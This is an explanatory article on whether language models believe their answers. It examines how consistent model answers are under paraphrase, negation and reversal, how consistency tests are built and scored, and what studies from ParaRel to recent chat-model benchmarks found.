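# Consistency under paraphrase, negation and reversal as a test of whether a language model believes its answers

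## What the consistency criterion says and why one answer is not enough

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions in sentences that read like a person's statements of belief. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models believe anything. Under the consistency criterion, one proposed way to test for belief, an answer expresses a belief only if it fits with the model's answers to logically related questions. A model fails the test if it gives one answer to a question and an incompatible answer when a user rewords the question, inserts a "not" or reverses it.

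The disagreement matters in practice because, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, people who test models for deception already presume that the models have beliefs. Deception is defined relative to what the deceiver believes. Smolin and Wilder also object that earlier research often equated a model's belief with its response to one prompt (the text a user submits). In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for attributing belief, and consistency is only one of them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites them in arguing against attributing beliefs on the basis of a single verbal report.

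### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to improve the prediction (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Given the words "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein's example). To write a whole answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

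The model's weights and the text in its context window together determine the probabilities at each step. The weights ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context window contains everything the network takes in at that step: the instructions, the user's question, earlier turns and the answer so far.

Most models that people talk to have been fine-tuned, which means they were trained further on narrower material after pretraining, the long first stage. Developers typically fine-tune on sample questions with good answers, then on responses that people have ranked. This may affect whether a model has beliefs. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth, whereas the internal states of a model that has only been pretrained just have to match its training text,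 true or not. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could give those states truth as a new standard and so turn them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concede that this argument is weaker because human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false.

Chance enters when the program picks a token, and the user or developer controls how much through a setting called temperature. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. At a temperature of 1, the program draws from those probabilities, so about one answer in five is "no". Lower temperatures favor the likelier token and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together, so "yes" comes up about 94% of the time at 0.5 and about 67% at 2. At zero, the program always takes the likeliest token. Two opposite answers to the same prompt may therefore reflect only sampling variation. Millière and Buckner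 report a similar objection from the philosophers Keeling and Street, that an estimate of a model's confidence based on how often it repeats an answer depends partly on the temperature setting.

### Sentences, propositions and beliefs

A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, and different sentences can express the same one. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same state of affairs. To believe a proposition is to take it as true, so the belief should not depend on which sentence expresses it.

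A network's probabilities, however, attach to tokens. Hofweber and colleagues try to bridge the gap by putting the question "Is it the case that p?", where p stands for any proposition, and reading off the probabilities of the possible replies. In its simplest form, their measure of how strongly a model believes p is

strength of belief in p = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

so that a model with 60% on "yes", 15% on "no" and the rest on evasions would get 0.8. (The full version adds up all the ways of assenting and all the ways of dissenting.) Reading the probabilities directly gets rid of sampling variation. It does nothing about wording, though: the 0.8 belongs to one sentence, and another sentence for the same proposition may yield a different number.

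### One claim, four questions

A user asks a model "Was Valentina Tereshkova the first woman in space?" and it correctly answers "yes". The model may have learned the fact. But it may also have a yes-bias, a tendency to agree whatever the question's content, or it may answer "yes" only because that name and phrase often occur together in the training text.

The user then rewords the question as "Did Valentina Tereshkova travel into space before any other woman did?" A second "yes" makes it less likely that the first depended on the stock phrase "first woman in space". It does not rule out yes-bias, because a model that agrees with everything would also pass this test.

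Negating a question tests whether a model would say "yes" either way. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space should answer "no" to "Is it true that Valentina Tereshkova was not the first woman in space?" If it answers "yes" to both questions, it has agreed with both a claim and its negation, and its first "yes" is then weak evidence of belief.

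The reversed question, "Who was the first woman in space?", gives the description without the name, so the model can't just agree and has to produce "Valentina Tereshkova" itself. If it answers "Sally Ride" (the first American woman in space, twenty years later), it contradicts its earlier "yes", because only one person can be first. If it answers "I don't know", it hasn't contradicted itself but has failed to recall something it just confirmed, and it is much less clear whether that counts against belief.

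A test can also ask about consequences of the claim. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) expect a system that believes eagles are birds to answer correctly that eagles lay eggs, but only "conditional on its other knowledge and reasoning abilities". The qualification is needed because a model could believe the claim about Tereshkova and still answer "Was the first woman in space a Soviet citizen?" incorrectly if it doesn't know her nationality.

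It matters whether the questions come in one conversation or in several. Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation starts the model from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts, which no experimenter can arrange with a human subject. Within a single conversation, the earlier answers stay in the context window and influence the later ones. The model that Kassner and colleagues used answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, but "no" when the question followed the statement that swallows are not fish. Agreement within a conversation can therefore come from the earlier text, while agreement across separate conversations has to come from the weights or from features that the prompts share.

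### Consistency as evidence, as necessary and as sufficient

The words "only if" in the criterion make consistency necessary for belief. Other writers treat consistency as evidence for belief, or as sufficient for it. An objection that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

Consistency is evidence of belief if a model that believes its answers is more likely to be consistent than one that doesn't. The strength of that evidence depends on what kind of non-believing model is the alternative. If a believer would give agreeing answers to a pair of paraphrases 95% of the time, and a model with a strong yes-bias would do so equally often, a pass does not favour either explanation. If the test also includes the negated question, the yes-biased model nearly always fails, so a pass becomes strong evidence against that particular explanation. Herrmann and Levinstein take a similarly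 graded view, though they apply it to representations inside the network rather than to answers. They hold that the more coherent a candidate representation is, other things being equal, the more sense it makes to think of it as belief-like. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found more or less coherent answers on the inputs it tested, but cautions that question-answering shows only a narrow part of a model's behaviour and that the same coherence might not appear elsewhere.

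Herrmann and Levinstein trace the claim that belief requires consistency to Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who treat some coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. On such a view, outputs that change across prompts, which Millière and Buckner list as a challenge to stable belief-like states in models, are a serious problem. But Smolin and Wilder observe that humans show all the contradictions that researchers hold against models. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because norms of rationality apply to the person and the person breaks them, while a toaster is arational, because no such norms apply to it. A person can therefore be irrational and still have beliefs. If one contradiction ruled out belief, hardly anyone would have beliefs, so the claim is plausible only if it requires *enough* consistency, and accounts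 of belief differ on how much that is.

The claim that consistency is sufficient for belief looks like the hardest of these to defend. Kassner and colleagues come close to making it when they write that a system "can be said to (appear to) believe" a proposition *if* it produces answers consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. Without the bracketed "appear to", a well-edited encyclopedia would count as believing that Tereshkova was the first woman in space, since all its entries agree. Hofweber and colleagues make the point with a dictionary, which carries information we can use to learn about the world but doesn't itself know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein worry more specifically that too many things other than belief are coherent. A network that sorted sentences by whether most Westerners believe them could be largely consistent across paraphrase and negation without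 tracking truth.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is agreement among answers, and answers that agree can all be false. A pupil who has wrongly learned that Sally Ride was the first woman in space might answer "Sally Ride" to the reversed question, "no" when asked whether it was Tereshkova, and "yes" when asked whether it is true that it was not Tereshkova. Her answers are all wrong, but nobody would doubt that she believes them, and their consistency is a good reason for thinking so.

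If a model affirms both a claim and its negation, at least one answer must be false, but consistent answers can also be false. An experimenter can test for consistency without knowing which answers are true. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so we can still check whether a model's answers about it cohere. They treat accuracy as a separate condition.

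### An early test, on small models

Peter Hase and colleagues explicitly applied the criterion in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They started from a very permissive idea of belief, Daniel Dennett's argument that even thermostats have beliefs, and then tested how consistent language models' answers were. The model for true/false judgements had 125 million weights and the one for open questions had 139 million, which is tiny by later standards. For each dataset, they fine-tuned five copies from different random starting points.

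Consistency can be measured in three ways. Paraphrase consistency is the rate at which a model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question. Entailment consistency is whether a model that accepts a claim also accepts what follows from it. Contrapositive consistency is whether a model that accepts an implication, such as that being a vertebrate implies having a brain, also accepts that lacking a brain implies not being a vertebrate.

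| Measure | Dataset | Example | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | zsRE, questions based on Wikipedia | "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" | 69.5% |
| Paraphrase | Wikidata5m, entries from a database of facts | Mary Good, "award received"; Mary Lowe Good, "winner of" | 25.84% |
| Entailment | LeapOfThought, true/false claims | A viper is a vertebrate, so it has a brain | 85.63% |
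| Contrapositive | LeapOfThought | No brain, so not a vertebrate | 16.51% |

The gap between the last two rows is the most instructive result, because a model that understood the link between vertebrates and brains should be able to apply it in both directions. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* connects the low contrapositive score with the models' tendency to answer "true". This yes-bias would also raise the entailment score wherever the entailed claim is true, which is a reason not to treat the 85.63% as evidence that the models understand logic.

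The Wikidata5m figure may make the models look less consistent than they are. Mary Good received several awards, so a model that names one medal for the first wording and a different honour for the second has not contradicted itself, even though its answers do not match. The paraphrases also swap in aliases and synonyms for database relations, which makes the prompts stilted.

The zsRE models answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, far below their rate of agreement with themselves, which supports treating consistency and accuracy as separate. The version published two years later, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), splits the paraphrase scores by whether the original answer was right. Agreement on zsRE was 91.82% for right answers and 61.39% for wrong ones, so the models repeated most of their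 errors when the wording changed. Some of those errors may have been false beliefs, in whatever sense the correct answers were true beliefs. Others may have been defaults, such as a well-known team name given for any obscure player. Paraphrase agreement alone cannot distinguish the two.

Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had limited belief-like qualities and that being belief-like comes in degrees. The 2023 version of their paper changed "beliefs" to "factual beliefs" in the title, and its abstract reported "only limited consistency" between them. These numbers describe small models from 2021, fine-tuned for single tasks, and are no guide to how a current chatbot handles a paraphrase. Smolin and Wilder tested models from 2026 and found that the most capable ones gave highly coherent answers across 16 different prompts.

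## How a consistency test is built and scored

To test whether a model is consistent about Valentina Tereshkova, someone has to choose a claim, write related questions, check that they are related as intended, ask them, and decide when two answers count as the same. Mistakes in any of these steps can look like inconsistency in the model. "Who was the first woman in space?" is a better question than one about Mary Good's awards, because it has only one answer, which won't change.

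### Choosing a logical relation

The second step, writing the related questions, requires deciding how they should relate to the first question. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed research from 2019 onwards and found no agreed definition of consistency, so they sorted the existing definitions into two groups. The formal group contains definitions that follow a rule of logic. In the table, f is the model's answer to an input and the arrow means "implies".

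| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p is true ⇔ not-p is false | A model that affirms "Tereshkova was first" denies "Tereshkova was not first" |
| Symmetry | f(x, y) = f(y, x) | "Do these two sentences contradict each other?" gets the same answer in either order |
| Transitivity | If X → Y and Y → Z, then X → Z | If vipers are snakes and snakes are reptiles, vipers are reptiles |
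| Semantic | f(X) = f(Y) if X and Y mean the same | Two paraphrases get the same answer |

The survey also lists an additive type but gives no rule for it. Its informal group contains moral consistency (holding compatible moral values across situations), norm consistency (applying the same norms to similar situations) and informational or factual consistency. Researchers often use "factual consistency" to mean that a summary agrees with its source document, which a model could achieve without its answers agreeing with one another.

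A model can break the negation rule by accepting both a claim and its negation or by rejecting both. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) writes the rule as an "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of the two to hold. It generates its test items automatically from databases of facts.

Symmetry holds only for relations that work both ways, such as "is married to" but not "is the mother of". Testing it is different from asking a reversed question, which keeps the relation the same and asks the model to supply the other item. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) tested symmetry on BERT, an early language model, by asking whether one sentence contradicted another. When BERT predicted a contradiction, there was about a 60% chance that it did not predict one with the sentences in the opposite order.

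The 60% is a share of only the cases in which BERT had predicted a contradiction. A transitivity score should likewise count only the cases in which the model accepts both premises. A model that denies that vipers are snakes can also deny that they are reptiles without breaking the rule. If the score counted every set of three claims, a model that accepted nothing would pass them all. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) reports consistency as one minus the rate of violations, which is informative only if the model could have broken the rule.

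### Checking that the relation holds

Paraphrases often drift in meaning. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. Some of the problems ask whether new information makes a claim more or less acceptable. One pairs the claim that it's okay to cancel a job interview with the information "You are too lazy to get out of bed". They accepted "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" as a paraphrase but rejected a version in which you feel sick, since sickness is a good reason to cancel. One author checked every paraphrase. On a sample of 100, four checkers agreed at a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

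Even so, their standard was too loose for a test of belief. They allowed "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", because the right answer to the problem stayed the same. But someone could believe that the man got a discount without believing that he had a coupon.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, set a stricter standard and automated most of the work:

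1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites the question several times, with prompts to vary its structure or tone.
2. A filter keeps only rewrites that share less than 80% of their words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each rewrite asks for exactly the same information.
4. A second, smaller model checks that the original implies the rewrite and the rewrite implies the original.

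Five people then judged about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so Faghih and colleagues repeated that test, keeping a paraphrase only if a second, stronger judge also approved it. They conclude that their findings didn't change, which is true of the overall pattern but not of the best models' scores. With the first set of paraphrases, GPT-4.1-mini's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across wordings on 2.66% of problems. With the stronger judge, this fell to 1.35%. For the much weaker GPT-3.5, it stayed at about 12.7%. A few bad paraphrases may therefore account for half the apparent inconsistency of a good model, though they hardly affect the score of a very inconsistent one.

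### Asking the questions and matching the answers

Each question goes into a new conversation, so that the model can't make its answers agree by reading the earlier ones. The tester then decides which answers match. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because the tester only has to compare letters, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used them for that reason. With open questions, the tester has to recognize that "Tereshkova" and "the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova" are the same answer.

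The judge is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. Faghih and colleagues had four models label each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including the two they considered stronger. The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models rate the safety of 141 chatbot responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. The problem is probably smaller for factual questions, such as the name of a cosmonaut, because the answers are less debatable than safety ratings.

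### Pairwise agreement

Suppose a model answers ten paraphrases of "Who was the first woman in space?" with "Valentina Tereshkova" seven times, "Sally Ride" twice and "I don't know" once. The simplest score is the share of the most common answer, 70%. A user who has received one answer may also want to know how likely a differently worded question is to produce the same one. Pairwise agreement measures this as the proportion of all pairs of answers that match.

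Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The seven "Tereshkova" answers make 21 matching pairs, the two "Sally Ride" answers make one, and the single "I don't know" makes none. So 22 of 45 pairs agree, or 49%. In general, if the answers occur n₁, n₂, … times and n is the total,

pairwise agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

The share of pairs that agree depends on how the remaining answers divide, unlike the share of the most common answer. A split of 7 and 3 also gives the most common answer a 70% share, but 24 of the 45 pairs agree.

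Faghih and colleagues report a closely related figure, the chance that two paraphrases drawn at random receive different labels. They allow the same paraphrase to be drawn twice, and a paraphrase always agrees with itself, so for the 7–2–1 split the chance of agreement is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% instead of 49%. The gap is larger with fewer wordings. If a test has only two wordings and a model answers them differently, it scores 0% when repeats are excluded and 50% when they are allowed.

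*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) instead counts how many different answers a model gives to six wordings of a multiple-choice question. This count is easy to understand but depends heavily on the number of wordings, because each additional one is another chance to give a different answer. Lunardi and colleagues found that the count rose steadily as they added paraphrases, and took this as a sign that the paraphrases were good. This is weak evidence, because adding a wording can never reduce the count, however bad the paraphrase. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase, which is better evidence, though still indirect, and they say that the paraphrases need manual checks.

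### Contradictions, wrong answers, "I don't know" and refusals

In the Tereshkova example, 14 of the 23 pairs that disagree set "Tereshkova" against "Sally Ride", which is a contradiction. The other nine pair a name with "I don't know", which is a less serious inconsistency. So the model contradicts itself in 31% of all pairs, although it fails to agree in 51%.

A wrong answer does not always lower the score. The two "Sally Ride" answers are both wrong, but they count as consistent because they agree. If one of them had been "Svetlana Savitskaya" (the second woman in space), the two would have contradicted each other, but a tester who recorded only "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" would still have counted them as a match. For mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues calculated some scores both ways, once with all wrong answers in one category and once with each wrong number in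 its own category.

The label "not attempted" also merges "I don't know" with refusal. "I don't know" is a claim about what the model knows. If the model gives the right name when the question is reworded, that suggests it has the fact but can't always retrieve it. A model that refuses may have been trained to avoid the topic, so its refusal gives little evidence of what it believes.

A model that rarely answers can look very consistent. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, Llama-3.1 8B received different labels across wordings for only 4.22% of questions, compared with 29.71% for the far more capable GPT-4.1. But in a run on part of the same set, the Llama model left 95.3% of questions unattempted and GPT-4.1 only 10.6%, so most of the Llama model's consistency came from not answering. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem when it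 measures variation over repeated runs by treating the variation as undefined, instead of zero, if a model gives fewer than two valid responses. A test of belief would do better still to report the contradictions among actual answers and give separate rates for wrong answers, "I don't know" and refusals.

### Agreement by chance

A respondent who pays no attention to the question can still agree with itself. Suppose it says "yes" with probability q, whatever the question. Two of its answers are both "yes" with probability q² and both "no" with probability (1 − q)², so

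chance agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 0.5, this is 50%. With q = 0.9, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, which would look respectable in a results table. With q = 1, it is 100%.

Something like the last case probably occurs in Lunardi and colleagues' data. Four of their 34 models have the same accuracy as one another, to two decimal places, on each of six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. Each question had four options, so these scores would be expected if all four models returned the same option number every time. They would then be perfectly consistent across paraphrases because their answers would not depend on the question.

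The usual remedy is to ask how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieved:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If chance agreement is 82%, observed agreement of 91% scores 0.5 and 82% scores 0. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic of this kind that social scientists developed for comparing human raters. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) considers several measures, including the phi coefficient, which works similarly for yes/no answers. Phi is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the answers to the two wordings are independent, and negative if the rewording tends to reverse them. Neither statistic helps with a model that says "yes" every time, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Adding a negated question helps because a respondent with q = 0.9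 gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, but a full correction for yes-bias takes more than this.

### Repeating the identical prompt

Sampling variation can also make a model look inconsistent. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" a probability of 20% under every wording of a question, so the wording has no effect. If a tester samples one answer per wording at a temperature of 1, the answers to two wordings will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the tester may report that rewording changed the answer in 32% of pairs.

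Repeating one prompt many times before varying the wording shows how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. This model would also agree with itself 68% of the time on a repeated prompt, so none of its disagreement comes from the wording. Another model might always say "yes" to half of the wordings and always "no" to the other half. It would agree with itself 100% of the time on a repeated prompt and about 50% across wordings, so all of its disagreement would come from the wording. *Prompt Stability Scoring* calculates alpha both across repeated runs of one prompt and across reworded prompts.

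A rate of changed answers can be misleading without a baseline. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues used paraphrase as their baseline, but a consistency test examines the effect of paraphrase itself and therefore has to use the unchanged prompt as its baseline.

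The size of the baseline depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% of the variance in originality and 33.70% of the variance in the number of ideas to repeated sampling from the same model. A tester who took one sample per prompt would wrongly attribute some of this variance to the prompts or the choice of model. The shares may well be smaller for factual questions, which leave less room for variety.

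Many testers set the temperature to zero instead. Messing objects that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. If "yes" has a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under the next, the answer flips although almost nothing has changed. Yang and colleagues point out that counting flipped answers also misses real changes in the model's output, such as a fall from 95% to 85%. Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice either. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran the same questions 20 times at temperature zero, with the same random seed and computing setup, and accuracy still varied from run to run. Repeating each prompt a few times is therefore worthwhile even at temperature zero.

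### Differences between problems and between wordings

A model that gets 80% of its answers right may know 80% of the facts and give those answers under any wording. Or it may half-know all of them and go wrong whenever the wording doesn't suit it. Srikanth and colleagues devised a measure that separates these cases. Their paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the probability that a model answers two paraphrases of the same problem either both correctly or both incorrectly. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

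P_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] over all problems

This is the same chance-agreement formula, with accuracy on the individual problem in place of q. They applied it to problems with two possible answers, where any two wrong answers must match, but wrong answers to open questions may differ.

The variance in correctness has two parts. One is the variance between problems, which is large if the model reliably gets some right and others wrong. The other is the variance between wordings of the same problem, which is the average of θ(1 − θ), and P_C equals 1 minus twice this average. The table shows three imaginary models on problems with five wordings each. All three have an accuracy of 80%, so their total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

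| Pattern of correct answers | P_C | Variance between problems | Variance between wordings | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of problems right in every wording, the rest wrong in every wording | 100% | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |
| Half of problems right in every wording, half right in three of five | 76% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 75% |
| Every problem right in four of five wordings | 68% | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |

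A model with accuracy A cannot have a P_C below 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 68% at 80% accuracy, so P_C should be read alongside accuracy. Srikanth and colleagues trained two simple programs that had a P_C of 100% on one set of problems but were right only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa, a stronger model, was 81.5% accurate on the same set with a P_C of 86.3%. By the formulas above, about 45% of its variance came from wording.

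In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied the same split to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found that changes to the prompt, including paraphrases, typos and stray spaces, could account for up to half of a model's variance. They ran each prompt only once, so the prompt's share also includes sampling variation, and they treat it as an upper bound. Separating the two requires running every prompt more than once.

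Messing did repeat his prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, he found that prompt wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance. The two results are compatible because his figure is for the model's average score, while Romanou and colleagues' is for individual answers. A rewording that turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right leaves the average unchanged. In Faghih and colleagues' data, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both with the original wordings and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but the two methods gave different labels to 23.12% of the questions.

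## Answers to paraphrased questions

ParaRel, an early test of paraphrase consistency, consists of 328 sentence patterns, such as "X was born in Y", that express 38 relations. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, took patterns from earlier test sets and Wikipedia, wrote more themselves, and asked two further experts to correct them. They tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them, unlike Hase and colleagues, who tested fine-tuned models in work that appeared the same year.

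BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT learn by filling in words missing from a sentence and could not hold a conversation, so a tester gives them a sentence with a gap, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___", and then another wording, "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". A consistent model fills both gaps with the same television network. The model's answer is the word it gives the highest probability, out of a list of answers that occur in the database for that relation. Without the list, a model might fill the gap with "tv", which fits the sentence but doesn't answer the question. The list makes the task easier, as Elazar and colleagues note, and means that a model can never decline to answer.

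They scored consistency by pairwise agreement on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer.

| Model | Right in the standard wording | Pairs of wordings that agree | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 48.7% | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
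| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The only perfectly consistent entry is the last row, a trivial program that ignores the subject of the sentence. The best real model gave inconsistent answers on nearly four in ten pairs.

Consistency differed widely between relations. BERT-large gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 92% of pairs about capital cities but only 44% of pairs about who owns what. Part of the reason may be that ownership changes over time, so texts from different years name different owners. Models also tended to be more consistent on relations where they were more accurate.

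Some failures seem to come from stock phrases. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with "Madagascar". People mostly write "native to Madagascar" about plants and animals, and the phrase may have influenced the answer more than the name did. BERT-large also gave some wrong answers consistently. It named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for three different wordings of the prompt, although the product's name contains the right answer.

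### Larger models and models that look things up

Two years later, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, used ParaRel to test whether larger models are more consistent. They first removed facts with more than one listed answer, such as a games console that the database credited to both Sony and Nintendo. On the remaining facts, BERT-large gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 60% of pairs. LLaMA, a newer model, scored 67% with 7 billion weights and 71% with 65 billion, a gain of about one percentage point for each doubling in size.

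Letting a model look things up helped more. Atlas, which retrieves 20 passages of Wikipedia text before it answers, scored 74% with only 330 million weights, about 1/200 as many as the largest LLaMA. It scored 60% with retrieval switched off, though Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that it was not designed to work without retrieval. This is a reason to switch off a chatbot's search tools when testing its beliefs. If the model reads the same page however the user words the question, its answers may agree because of the page.

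Hagström and colleagues also found that the test produced some of the inconsistency. A few patterns produce awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on them. Some answer lists contain both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", so a model that gives one and then the other is marked inconsistent even though the two answers don't contradict each other.

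### Chat models answering in their own words

In a more recent study, from July 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models that wrote their own answers and could decline to give one. They used 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500 (a set of harder mathematics problems), along with the paraphrases that had passed their filters. Each model answered each wording once, with random sampling turned off. The table gives the mismatch rate, the percentage of questions on which the answer to the original wording got a different label from the most common label across wordings.

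| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 16.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.7 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.8 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 9.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 |
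| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16.3 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 16.3 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

The two lowest figures for SimpleQA, for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, belong to models that declined to answer more than 95% of the questions.

Average accuracy across paraphrases was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording and never more than 7.3 points away. Accuracy can stay this stable even when many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues' percentages imply that GPT-4.1 answered 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 399 by majority vote over the wordings. Between the two, 45 questions went from correct to incorrect or not attempted, 46 became correct, and another 54 moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

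The gains also make it less likely that the losses arose simply because the models had memorized the published benchmark questions. A model that had only memorized the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases, but GPT-4.1 did just as well.

The mismatch rate compares labels, so it counts switches between an answer and no answer but misses changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 65.6% by majority vote, so switches between an answer and no answer must make up at least half of its 19.1% mismatch rate. Results on the mathematics sets suggest how many changes between wrong answers the rate can miss. On MATH-500, Llama-3 8B's answers to two random wordings of a problem got different labels 11% of the time but were different numbers 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3% and 5%, so the problem mainly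 affects models that are often wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 80% of SimpleQA, so its low mismatch rate there may miss many changes between wrong answers.

The mathematics results are weaker evidence about belief, because a model that gets a sum wrong in one wording may have made a calculation error without having held any opinion about the answer beforehand.

### When the model doesn't know that the questions are the same

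A model might fail a paraphrase test because it doesn't treat the two wordings as equivalent, just as a person who has never learned that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus can give different answers about them without being irrational. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, addressed this by having the tested model, GPT-3.5, write the paraphrases and translations itself. If the model wrote the second wording as a restatement of the first, an inconsistency is hard to explain by a failure to recognize that they mean the same. They still found many inconsistent answers, even to questions about simple facts.

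Faghih and colleagues' data contain a newer example, which they don't discuss. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and approved all their paraphrases and was also one of the 13 models they tested. Its answers still changed label on 11.1% of TruthfulQA questions.

GPT-4.1 and the Qwen-3 models, the newest in the table, came out in spring 2025. The larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent than the smaller ones, and Smolin and Wilder found that the best models of 2026 gave highly coherent answers. Current chatbots may well do better than these figures suggest.

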